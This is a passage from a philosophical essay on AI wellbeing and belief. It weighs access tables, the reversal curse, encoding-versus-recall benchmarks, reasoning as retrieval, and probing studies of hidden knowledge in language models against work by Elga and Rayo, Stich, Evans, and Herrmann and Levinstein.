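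An opponent could agree about the white field and still think that consciousness matters. Perhaps a satisfied desire is good for someone only if they can feel something about its object, and seeing white does not give them that ability. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini regard such restrictions as ad hoc, since the usual theories of desire do not mention experience. But someone who starts out more confident that wellbeing requires feeling than that any of those theories is correct could reasonably reject the theories instead.

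Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also have to explain why their view does not imply that characters in novels have wellbeing. A novelist might work out in detail what each character believes and wants, and then what the character would do. They compare the characters to a marionette, and suggest that a system has no mental states of its own if the explanation of everything it does depends on someone else's thoughts about that very behaviour. They use the same test to exclude companies such as Microsoft.

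This test may exclude the agents in Smallville too. The language model receives a description of a character and the character's memories, then writes a plan for that character. If it does this by thinking about what such a character would do, it is in the same position as the novelist. The agent would pass the test only if the model had no such thoughts or counted as part of the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do count the model as part of the agent, comparing it to a cerebral cortex, whereas a novelist is not part of her characters. But a single model can run every agent in the town, so it is not obviously part of any one of them.

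Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it reasonable to be at least 10 per cent confident that some current AI systems have wellbeing, though they do not claim to have proved it. To show that such a chance matters morally, they ask us to imagine a button that pays ten dollars and has a 10 per cent chance of torturing a real person, and otherwise only makes a robotic dummy jerk around. Pressing it would be wrong. But torture is an extreme harm, and a small chance of frustrating an agent that is planning a party is much easier to justify. Deleting the agent's notes might be more serious if it has beliefs and desires, because this would remove most of them. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with a person's surroundings could sometimes be as bad as interfering with the person.

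## Facts that can be recalled for one question and not another

If Otto files his notes under place names, he can look up the museum's address in seconds. But if someone asks him what there is to see on 53rd Street, he may have to read every page to find the answer, even though it is in the notebook. Elga and Rayo describe a similar problem in *Fragmentation and information access* (2019). Hackers in the early 1980s often had a phone number and wanted the name of the person at the other end, because knowing the name made it easier to win that person's trust. An ordinary phone book contains the name, but finding it could mean checking hundreds of pages. Hackers therefore prized reverse phone books, which list the same people by number. The two books contain the same information and differ only in which questions a reader can answer quickly.

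People can often recall a fact when asked one question but not when asked another. In Elga and Rayo's main example, Jack has a neighbour he rarely sees, Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H, but if someone asks for the name of the person in 23-H, he insists that he knows it and can't come up with it.

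Most people also need a moment to think of an English word that ends in "mt". One answer is "dreamt". Anyone who can spell "dreamt" had this information before hearing the puzzle, and might well react to the answer by thinking "I knew that already". Elga and Rayo suggest that the puzzle still isn't trivial because solving it means making that information available for a new purpose.

### Jack's access table

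To describe someone like Jack, Elga and Rayo use an access table, a list that pairs each elicitation condition with the information available under it. "Available" here means immediately available. Jack's table, cut down to the two conditions that matter, looks like this:

| Elicitation condition | Information accessible |
|---|---|
| Someone gives Jack the name and asks for the apartment | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
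| Someone gives Jack the apartment and asks for the name | Nothing relevant |

Jack can answer one of the questions but not the other, so we can't simply say whether he believes that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden. If he does, we should expect him to answer both questions, and if he doesn't, we should expect him to answer neither.

One could say instead that Jack has no belief until someone asks, and then quickly forms one. Elga and Rayo ask what it is about Jack beforehand that lets him answer so easily when he hears the name. If it is a memory, a full description of his mind has to include which questions bring that memory back, and the table records this.

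It is also not enough to call a person with a patchy table confused or uncertain. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. A second witness picks beardless men but describes a bearded one. Both are confused about the beard, and one could say that both believe contradictory things. These descriptions are accurate, but the police can't use them to predict which witness will do what.

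People can also use some information when acting but not when answering a question. A cyclist typically starts a right turn by steering left. Every competent cyclist uses this information on the road, but most describe the opposite when they explain how to ride.

### Do access tables explain anything?

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that theories of this kind only redescribe what they are supposed to explain. In his example, Magellan believes that Apple Street runs north-south, that Banana Street runs east-west, and that the two are parallel. He has never had all three beliefs in mind at once, so he hasn't noticed that they conflict, and the directions he gives vary with the occasion. On the theory Norby attacks, Magellan's beliefs lie in separate fragments, and he acts on a belief when its fragment is active.

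As far as Norby can see, calling a fragment active means only that the beliefs in it are guiding what Magellan does. The theory then reduces to the tautology that Magellan is disposed to act as if the streets are parallel when he is disposed to act that way. Psychologists can say something more useful about when memories come back. For example, someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may be able to after seeing the letters "Sal". But if we add facts like this to the theory, they explain everything the fragments were meant to explain, so the fragments are no longer needed.

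An access table can go wrong if its rows are too narrow. If Jack's table had a separate row for every wording of a question and every person who might ask it, it would be a list of things Jack does. Elga and Rayo accept this, citing Norby. They want rows narrow enough to capture as much of a person's rational behaviour as possible, but broad enough to keep the description reasonably systematic.

Jack's first row seems to pass. From that row and what he wants, we can predict that he will address a letter to Beatrice Ogden correctly, send a courier with her parcel to the right door, and name some other apartment if he wants to protect her from a debt collector. We don't need to have seen him do any of these things, so the row is more than a list. Norby is right that the table doesn't explain why the other row is empty. Elga and Rayo leave out the mechanism that would explain it because they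 want to be able to say that two creatures have the same information even if their minds work in completely different ways.

Norby also considers a weaker theory, on which a person who believes something will act on it in some circumstances. He objects that this is also true of states that are not beliefs. Suppose a friend says that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. You know the tooth isn't gold, but to keep the conversation moving you talk for the next few minutes as though it were, so you act on a claim you don't believe.

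Elga and Rayo can avoid this objection because they deny that having information in one row is enough for belief. They think we can appropriately ascribe a belief when the table predicts enough of the behaviour people associate with it, an idea they take from Schwitzgebel. If the police later asked you to describe the thief, you would not mention a gold tooth, so you fail this test. Jack probably passes, since he can direct a visitor to Beatrice Ogden's door and would surely recognise her name if someone suggested it. How much behaviour is enough remains vague, and Elga and Rayo doubt that any simple principle could settle it.

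In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz describes a weak chess player who overlooks a checkmate in two moves, although he knows every fact that a friend would mention in explaining it. The player can put two or three such facts together but not seven or eight, and dividing his beliefs into fragments does not explain why. Schwarz thinks the real difficulty is retrieving information in the format the task requires from a store that holds it in many formats. Jack's table does not explain this difficulty either, but Schwarz's account is a good description of what goes wrong in language models, where the format can be as simple as the order in which two names appeared in a sentence.

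### The reversal curse

The edited GPT-J that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome had a table like Jack's. It could name the city when asked about the tower, but not the tower when asked about the city. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that ordinary training produces the same pattern. GPT-4 could say that Tom Cruise's mother was Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. In a test on 1,000 celebrities, it could identify a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time. When given those parents' names and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33 per cent of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

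People write about Tom Cruise's mother much more often than about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, which may account for the gap. Berglund and colleagues could not inspect GPT-4's training data, so they also invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about them. One was Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They wrote each fact in 30 wordings but always kept the name and the description in the same order.

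When the description came first in training, the largest model gave the correct name 96.7 per cent of the time. When the name came first, it gave the correct description 50 per cent of the time, partly because descriptions are harder to reproduce exactly. When tested in the reverse order, it scored 0.1 and 0.0 per cent respectively. It did not even assign the correct name a higher probability than a randomly chosen one. Larger datasets did not help, nor did including other facts in both orders.

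The problem disappears when the sentence is in the context window. A model that reads that Daphne Barrington directed the film can easily identify the director when asked. So an AI agent that retrieves a fact from its notes can use it in either direction, while a model that learned the same sentence in training may be able to use it in only one direction.

### Encoding and recall

The invented celebrities show what happens when a model is trained on a fact in one order only. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) examines real facts, and asks whether a model that gets a fact wrong has failed to store it (an empty shelf) or has stored it but can't recall it (a lost key). The study tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

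In the encoding tests, the model saw the beginning of the Wikipedia passage, typically about a hundred words, stopping just before the fact. It had to either continue the passage or answer a question about what came next, and success at either task counted as encoding the fact. The knowledge tests left out the passage and asked four questions, two in the direction of the original sentence and two in reverse. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it succeeded on all four. The encoding tests allowed no reasoning, so that a model could not work out a fact it had never stored. The knowledge tests were run both with and without reasoning.

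The model answered each question eight times, and its score was the number of correct answers divided by the total number of correct and incorrect answers. A vague answer, such as "a band from Manchester" when the correct answer was the band's name, counted as neither. The model succeeded on a question only if it scored above 0.5, so four correct and four incorrect answers counted as a failure.

One of their examples is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. Suppose that a model completes the passage correctly seven times out of eight. Its grade is 0.875, so the fact is encoded. Asked where Oasis first played, it is right seven times with one wording and six times with the other, which is also enough. But asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, it is right only three times and then twice, for grades of 0.375 and 0.25. The fact is encoded but not known.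 If the model passes all four questions once it is allowed to reason, Calderon and colleagues classify the fact as one it can recall only with thinking. With these invented scores, its access table is:

| Elicitation condition | Correct out of 8 | Information accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the Wikipedia passage | 7 | Oasis first played at the Boardwalk |
| Say where Oasis first played, without reasoning | 7 and 6 | Oasis first played at the Boardwalk |
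| Say which band first played at the Boardwalk, without reasoning | 3 and 2 | Nothing reliable |
| Say which band first played at the Boardwalk, after reasoning | 7 and 6 | Oasis first played at the Boardwalk |

"Nothing reliable" is a little harsh, because a model that names Oasis three times out of eight does far better than it would by guessing among all bands. Elga and Rayo prefer to fill the rows with degrees of confidence rather than facts that are either present or absent, and that would suit this model better.

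GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent of them according to the paper's introduction, or 26 to 34 per cent according to its results. Models trained to reason recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Even with reasoning, the frontier models missed 11 to 12 per cent of all the facts.

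Neither definition fits belief well. Encoding requires success in only one condition, which is close to the view that Elga and Rayo reject. By that standard Jack believes his neighbour's name is Beatrice Ogden, but you might also count as believing in the gold tooth. Knowledge in this sense requires success in every condition tested, so Jack does not know who lives in 23-H. Belief is presumably somewhere between the two. If so, GPT-5, when it answers without reasoning, believes fewer than 95 per cent of these facts, but may well believe more than the two-thirds or three-quarters that it can recall in both directions.

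The failures also help to answer Norby. A table that needed a separate row for every change of wording would explain very little. But Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests comparing questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions. Recall of individual facts may still depend on wording, but across the benchmark it depended on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74 per cent on reverse ones. A table with one row for each direction therefore describes something general about the model.

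How well known a fact was mattered even more. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most-visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least-visited. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular and 63.3 per cent of the obscure. Larger models differ from smaller ones mostly in how much they store. In the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion weights cut encoding failures from 85 to 23 per cent, while recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

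Some apparent failures of recall are failures to answer in the expected form. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning and, according to an automatic marker, incorrectly afterwards. In 77.3 per cent of cases, the new answer was marked wrong because it had the wrong format or was too wordy. Putting four worked examples in the prompt recovered 90 per cent of the answers. Calderon and colleagues used a language model as the marker, which should be more forgiving than a program that looks for an exact match.

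Calderon and colleagues also turned the questions into multiple choice, and the disadvantage of reverse questions disappeared. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. They conclude that the models have the association in both directions and merely fail to recall it in one. I don't think this follows. A multiple-choice question about the Boardwalk includes the name "Oasis", so the model can use the association in the direction it learned, from the band to the club. Similarly, someone with an ordinary phone book and a list of four names can quickly find which of them has a given number without a reverse phone book.

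More capable models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 3, so these percentages will become outdated. But the reversal curse still appears when a model learns a fact in only one order. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on facts about invented celebrities like Daphne Barrington. Without reasoning, the model could not produce the name from a description, even in 16 attempts.

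### Giving the model the start of the answer

People who can't think of a word often get it once they hear how it begins. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (October 2026), Sok, Yeom and colleagues tried this with 16 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 270 million to 72 billion weights. When a model answered a factual question wrongly, they supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. They focused on answers at least two tokens long, because otherwise the hint would be the whole answer.

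On the English questions, this one token corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, while a random token made the models less accurate. In checks on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, and a generic opening to an answer made no difference. The improvement therefore depends on the token being the right one.

But the right token might help by giving information away. Sok and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics. If that person hears that it starts with "P", they can guess Paris, but we wouldn't say they knew it all along.

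To see how much of the effect was guessing, the researchers looked at questions where the correct start was not among the model's likely first tokens. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two that ask for a place, and tested each question with the first token of its own correct answer and with the first token of its partner's. They chose pairs where the model had assigned about equal probability to the right and wrong starts. A model that is only guessing the city should continue "P" and "L" with equal confidence. The four models tested were more confident after the correct start in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

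This is good evidence that the models have some information about the answer beyond what the token supplies, but weaker evidence that they have the answer itself. In a third or more of cases the models were more confident after the wrong token, and for those questions the token may well have worked as a clue. The models also changed their answers about equally often after either kind of token. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, did so in 74 per cent of cases after the correct token and 78 per cent after the wrong one.

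Sok and colleagues also tested whether reasoning could correct the same errors as the hint. They had Llama 3.1 8B reason through each question 16 times without a hint. At least one attempt was right for 77 per cent of the errors the hint had corrected, compared with 59 per cent of all the model's errors. For the 70-billion-weight version, the figures were 62 and 47 per cent. This suggests that the hint often leads to answers the model could have reached without it. But someone who didn't know the answer would also be more likely to guess it in 16 attempts than in one, especially if it was easy to guess.

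The models are worse than Jack at finding the right start for themselves. When Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 first characters and choose the continuation it was most confident about, it gained little, because it usually preferred its own wrong answer. Jack at least realises that he hasn't got the name yet, but it is unclear whether models can tell when they have an answer they can't produce. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) notes evidence that models' confidence carries some information about what they know, but also that other researchers regard models' statements about themselves as stories made up afterwards.

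### One stored fact or two

The phrase "lost keys" suggests that a model has one record of a fact but can't always retrieve it. Alternatively, the model may store "Oasis first played at the Boardwalk" and "the band that first played at the Boardwalk was Oasis" as separate records, and may have one without the other.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for a shared record in models that had overcome the reversal curse. These models had learned by filling in hidden parts of sentences, so they sometimes had to predict a name from the description that followed it. On invented celebrities, one kind of model got 86.4 per cent of reverse questions right, and another got 45 per cent. Both scores fell to zero when the researchers stopped hiding the names.

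They then compared the models' internal activity just before answering in each direction. If both answers came from one record, the activity for a fact and its reverse should have been more alike than the activity for unrelated facts, but the two were far apart. They also used a probe to look for a consistent step from any fact to its reverse. In one kind of model, the probe could not distinguish this step from a step to an unrelated fact. In the other, it could not distinguish the step from one to another fact about the same person. They concluded that the models had stored the two directions as separate entries.

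This makes it less plausible that the models store a single record of each fact and have trouble reaching it from one direction. The training seems to have given them a second record, stored in the reverse direction. But these models were small, with at most 4 billion weights, and the probe could detect only simple, linear patterns. They had also been trained out of the reversal curse. A model that still has it might store only the forward record, in which case there would be no reverse record that it was failing to reach.

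In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small left-to-right models from scratch on invented families. After reading that A is the father of B, a model could say that the son of A is B, even if it had never read this about those two people. At their best, the models answered more than 95 per cent of such questions correctly, so they had learned how "father" and "son" are related. But these questions still put A before B, as in training. When the models had to start from B and produce A, accuracy dropped substantially. Zhu and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to the order in which the models read and write, not to a failure to understand the relation.

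There is also some evidence that a model can reverse a fact without reading it in reverse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports an experiment with 100 made-up married couples. A model that learned only who each woman's husband was could not name any husband's wife. The researchers then added sentences that sound empty, saying for example that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice. With these sentences, which never name the husband, the model could name the wife in nearly 50 per cent of cases. It seems to have derived the reverse answer from the forward fact and a general connection between husbands and wives.

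Whether a model has one entry or two makes no difference to Elga and Rayo. An ordinary phone book contains the same information as a reverse one, and an access table records only which questions the reader can answer. The difference matters more to representationalists, for whom an entry that works only from the band to the club is a poor candidate for a belief, because its parts don't recombine as the parts of a thought should.

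### Looking up an answer or working it out

Most people now use models that can reason before they answer, so the rows of the table that allow reasoning are often the ones that matter in practice. When reasoning brings out a fact that a model couldn't produce at once, the model may be looking up something it already believed, as Otto does when he opens his notebook, or it may be working out something it didn't believe before.

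Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why reasoning helps with simple factual questions, which don't seem to require any. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less.

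One question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 without reasoning, but gave the correct year, 2018, after repeating "Let me think" many times. Those words contain no clue to the year, so the model apparently had the date stored and needed more computation to retrieve it. This is a slower version of Otto's lookup, and slowness alone was not a problem in the case of Inga's friend Lucy.

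Real reasoning helped more than filler did, and much of the extra benefit came from recalling related facts. The model gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, but when it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from its reasoning, removed those that gave away the answer, and showed the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. It again got the answer right. Similarly, Elga and Rayo point out that many of us have to go through the motions of tying our shoes, at least in imagination, to say which thumb we loop the lace around. I would count both as access, since the earlier kings and the earlier steps help bring back the answer but don't logically imply it.

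Otto's notebook is safer in one respect, because reading it doesn't add new entries. A model can make up a fact while reasoning and then rely on it. When every fact the researchers could check in Gemini's reasoning was true, it answered correctly 41.4 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 71.1 per cent on the other. When at least one was false, the figures were 26.4 and 32.2 per cent. Harder questions explain part of this difference, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

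Calderon and colleagues offer the best evidence that reasoning mostly retrieves what is already stored. With reasoning, models got right 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5 to 20 per cent of those they had not encoded. The researchers acknowledge that a model which has not encoded a fact may also lack the related facts from which to infer it. But a fact such as where a band played its first gig usually cannot be inferred from others, so retrieval is the more likely explanation.

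Chaudhry and colleagues taught Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason about its invented celebrities in a way that is much less like looking something up. In one example, the model had to name the free-diver who swam with the Kraken. It recalled Cassidy Hammond, the architect of a floating city, and moved on because an architect is not a diver. It then went through a hoverboard racer, a novelist, an astronaut and many others, checking each in the direction it had learned. Someone with an ordinary phone book would have to search the same way to find the name that goes with a number. The method sometimes worked but rarely succeeded on a single attempt, and the model did far better with all the facts in its context window.

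In another of their experiments, the model learned the equivalent of "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded", with invented words, and had to conclude that dogs are warm-blooded. When it could reason first, it did about as well as a model that had all the facts in its context. The model was clearly working out the conclusion, but it may already have believed it, because a conclusion it can derive quickly may be an implicit belief in Dennett's sense. Elga and Rayo also think it matters little whether information is stored or derived when needed. They borrow a comparison with people who order books, who want them quickly but don't care whether the seller has a copy in the warehouse or prints one on demand.

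So whether the model retrieves an answer or derives it matters less than whether it reaches it quickly and reliably. By this standard, a model that can name Oasis after a little thought, however the question is worded, already believed before anyone asked that they first played at the Boardwalk. This assumes that the model is normally allowed to think before it answers. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models don't do their best reasoning by default when recalling a fact, although further training can improve it. If a model needs special instructions to find an answer, we should be more reluctant to say that it already believed that answer.

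The model searching for the free-diver's name has the information, but until it finds the name it does not believe, in any useful sense, that this name is the answer. It is like someone who knows how to spell "dreamt" but has not yet solved the puzzle. A person who solves the puzzle will probably remember the solution, but the model has to search again in the next conversation unless it has written the answer in its notes.

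## Unconscious grammar and answers only a probe can read

Someone who finally thinks of "dreamt" can state the answer and use it in other ways. Some of what people store is never available like that. English speakers shorten "he is tall" to "he's tall", but not "she is taller than he is" to "she is taller than he's". They are following some rule, and they notice at once when a learner breaks it, but few can state it, even with more time to think.

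In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) calls a state subdoxastic if it carries information and helps to produce beliefs but isn't itself a belief. When a speaker hears a new sentence and simply comes to believe that it is grammatical, stored information about her language's grammar presumably helps to produce that belief. Stich writes as if speakers store grammatical rules one by one, though he suspects that they don't.

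His other examples come from vision. In experiments by Béla Julesz, people looked at two copies of a pattern of random dots, one with each eye. When Julesz moved a patch of dots sideways in one copy, they saw the patch float in front of the other dots or behind them. Their visual systems must have registered the shift, but they could report only the depth. E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of the same young woman, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in that photograph, but generally couldn't say how the two differed.

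### Access and integration

Stich thinks that beliefs, unlike these states, are accessible to consciousness and inferentially integrated. A belief is accessible in that a normal, cooperative adult will report it when asked and will be aware of it when she thinks about the matter. It is integrated in that it can combine with almost any other belief to produce new ones. Suppose a linguist believes that if English has a certain rule, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she comes to believe that English has the rule, she will probably conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken. But the same rule may have governed her own speech since childhood without ever leading her to that conclusion.

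The pupil experiment is a difficult case for the access requirement. If Hess had asked the men about the pupils, some of them might have noticed the difference, much as a person recalls her mother's maiden name only when someone asks. Stich answers that the question about the name brings back a belief she already had, while the question about the pupils starts a process that forms a new one. To explain this difference, he has to appeal to integration. If one of the men also believed that the retouched photograph showed larger earlobes, he still wouldn't conclude that several of the woman's features were larger unless he first became aware of the pupils.

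Stich also allows an exception to the access requirement. He is willing to count the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis, because something is supposed to be blocking access that the person would otherwise have. He is much more reluctant to accept a belief that is by its nature closed to awareness.

Integration is a matter of degree. Stich claims only that grammatical information is largely isolated, because it does lead to some beliefs, such as beliefs about what another person has just said. Ordinary beliefs can also be less well connected than he suggests, as the examples of Schwarz's chess player and Jack show. There seems to be a continuous range from a rule of grammar to a fully integrated belief, with Jack's information fairly close to the belief end.

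A later philosophy blog post, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, considers a case in which a state has only one of Stich's two features. Someone is disposed to judge that a principle of syntax is true, and believes that if it is true then Chomsky is mistaken, but is not disposed to conclude that he is mistaken. We would naturally say that this person believes the principle and is being irrational. But if they never drew any conclusion from it, on any subject, their judgment would start to look like a sentence they had learned to recite.

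Neither feature gives a sharp boundary, but integration is much more useful for studying language models because researchers can test whether a piece of information combines with other information. Nobody knows whether anything in a model is accessible to consciousness. Researchers can at most check whether the model can report the information, which is only half of what Stich meant by access.

Stich also explains why processing information is not enough for belief. Gilbert Harman had argued that people use the stimulation of their retinas to infer how far away things are. Since he took inference to be a relation between beliefs, he concluded that there is some reason to say that people believe the retinal data. Stich accepts that early vision may involve real inference, but he takes this to show that states other than beliefs can take part in inference. If psychologists called all these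 states beliefs, he says, they would need a new word for the ones people call beliefs now. Similarly, finding that a model computes with some information does not by itself show that the model believes it.

### What a state can be used for

Gareth Evans (1981), in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*, compares a man who believes that a food is poisonous with a rat that avoids the food because eating it once made the rat ill. The rat may be able to use its information only to avoid the food. The man can also use his belief to warn a friend, poison an enemy, or build up a resistance by taking tiny doses. Evans holds that a belief must be available for many projects, and that its effect on each depends on what else the person believes. A speaker's tacit knowledge of grammar is more like the rat's information, because it has little use beyond speaking and understanding.

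Evans still thinks tacit knowledge is real, and he explains what it consists in. For a language with only ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences, one theory could list the meaning of each sentence separately, in a hundred rules. Another could have a rule for each word and one for combining them, twenty-one in all. The two theories assign the same meanings, so a speaker who understands every sentence fits both. For Evans, the speaker tacitly knows the rule for a name, say "Ann", if a single state in them explains why they understand all ten sentences about Ann. Damage to that state should affect their understanding of all ten sentences, whereas a speaker who had learned a list could lose just one. Someone who learns a new name from one or two sentences should also immediately understand it in the others.

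Researchers can run this kind of test on a language model by altering one part of it and recording which answers change. If a single alteration changes many answers, those answers probably have a common cause. But a common cause is not enough for belief, since the speaker's rule for "Ann" also has many effects, all of them within language. To tell whether a model's state is a belief, researchers also have to find out what else the model can do with it.

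### Answers that a model ranks first but does not give

Before the experiments with "Let me think", Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied in *Inside-Out* whether models store answers that they cannot produce. To measure a model's knowledge of a question, they collected plausible correct and incorrect answers and gave each a score. The model's knowledge, K, is the fraction of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. K is 1 when every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one.

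The scores can be external or internal. External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to words. One is the probability that it generates the answer, with or without a correction for length. Another is the probability that it outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe that reads the model's activity as it processes the question and answer together. If the probe ranks answers significantly better than any external score does, the researchers say the model has hidden knowledge.

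One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
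| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. When the answers are ranked by probability of generation, "Volvo" ranks above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8, or 0.375. When the model judges the answers itself, "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", but ties do not count, so K is 5/8, or 0.625. The probe puts all eight pairs in the right order, so its K is 1. For this question, the internal score is 60 per cent higher than the best external one.

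The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. It tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all very small by current standards. The probe did better than all the external scores for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from the model for each question. For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the list themselves. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked this answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2 per cent when they counted only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1 per cent.

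The probe could not have learned these answers in training, because the researchers trained it on other facts. It also seems unlikely to have learned to prefer improbable answers, because the correct answers in its training data were the model's first choices. Training on those should, if anything, have led it to favour answers that the model was likely to give. The study is therefore good evidence that the models contain information about facts they fail to state.

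It is less clear that they believe those facts. The probe works only after someone has supplied the answer, so it measures something closer to recognition than to recall. Jack would also recognise his neighbour's name, but he would say that he did, whereas Gemma, when asked, was as confident about "BMW Group" as about "Volvo Buses". The model also may not endorse the answer that the probe ranks highest. The probe gave "Volvo" a score of 0.080, which amounts to classifying it as incorrect, but "Volvo" still scored higher than every wrong answer.

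The researchers used one wording for each question, and Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that the model might give some of the hidden answers if prompted differently. The researchers also chose not to test related facts. A model that believed Volvo made the B58 should be able to conclude that the maker was Swedish rather than German. If it could not, the information would be isolated in the way Stich describes.

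A larger system may still be able to use information that the model cannot. When the three models gave one answer per question, they were right 21.2 per cent of the time on average. This rose to 23.7 per cent when the probe chose the best of the 1,000 samples, and to 32 per cent when the researchers also added the correct answer wherever it was missing. If developers built the probe into an assistant, some of the stored information would help determine what the assistant said. The whole system would then have access to information that the model alone could not reach, as Otto does with his notebook.

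### Four requirements for a belief-like representation

The ranking test does not say how else the information must behave to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for an internal representation of truth, by which they mean a way for the model to mark a sentence internally as true or false:

- accuracy: it should mostly be right about things the model can be expected to know;
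- coherence: it should treat a sentence and its negation as opposites, give the same verdict on different wordings of the same claim, and work for combinations of sentences;
- uniformity: the same method of reading it should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers;
- use: the model should rely on it, in the way one relies on a belief, in working out what to write.

All four come in degrees, and a representation that meets them better is more like a belief.

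A probe's accuracy alone does not show that a model represents truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, with good results on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". Herrmann and Levinstein tried such probes on sentences with "not" in them. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had not found a representation of truth, because a system that represents "Penguins can fly" as false should represent "Penguins cannot fly" as true.

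Researchers can rule out this kind of failure by testing for coherence, which doesn't require knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent system should be sure that it is one or the other. Coherence is not enough either, because a probe could pass both tests by tracking whether most Westerners believe a sentence, a property that behaves much like truth across a large set of sentences. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by implanting false facts and probing for them, since the implanted facts will differ from widely held opinion.

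Uniformity is the hardest requirement to justify as a condition on belief. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that it is largely practical. If a model marked truth one way for cities and another way for plants, it might still have beliefs about both, but researchers would have trouble reading them. A better reason to care about uniformity is that a common format would make it easier for the model to combine a belief about plants with one about cities. But if the model could combine them without one, it would be odd to deny that it had beliefs just because it stored them in different formats.

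### Information that the model does not use

A radiologist can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, because the bones develop in a regular order. The child's bones carry information about her age, but she doesn't consult them when someone asks how old she is. A probe can likewise find information in a model that the model doesn't use. Suppose a user asks a model for the price of three tins of gray paint at four dollars each. A probe can probably tell from the model's activity that the user writes with American spelling. To test whether the model uses this information to work out the price, researchers can change that activity to the pattern for British spelling. If the model still answers "12 dollars", it had the information but did not use it here.

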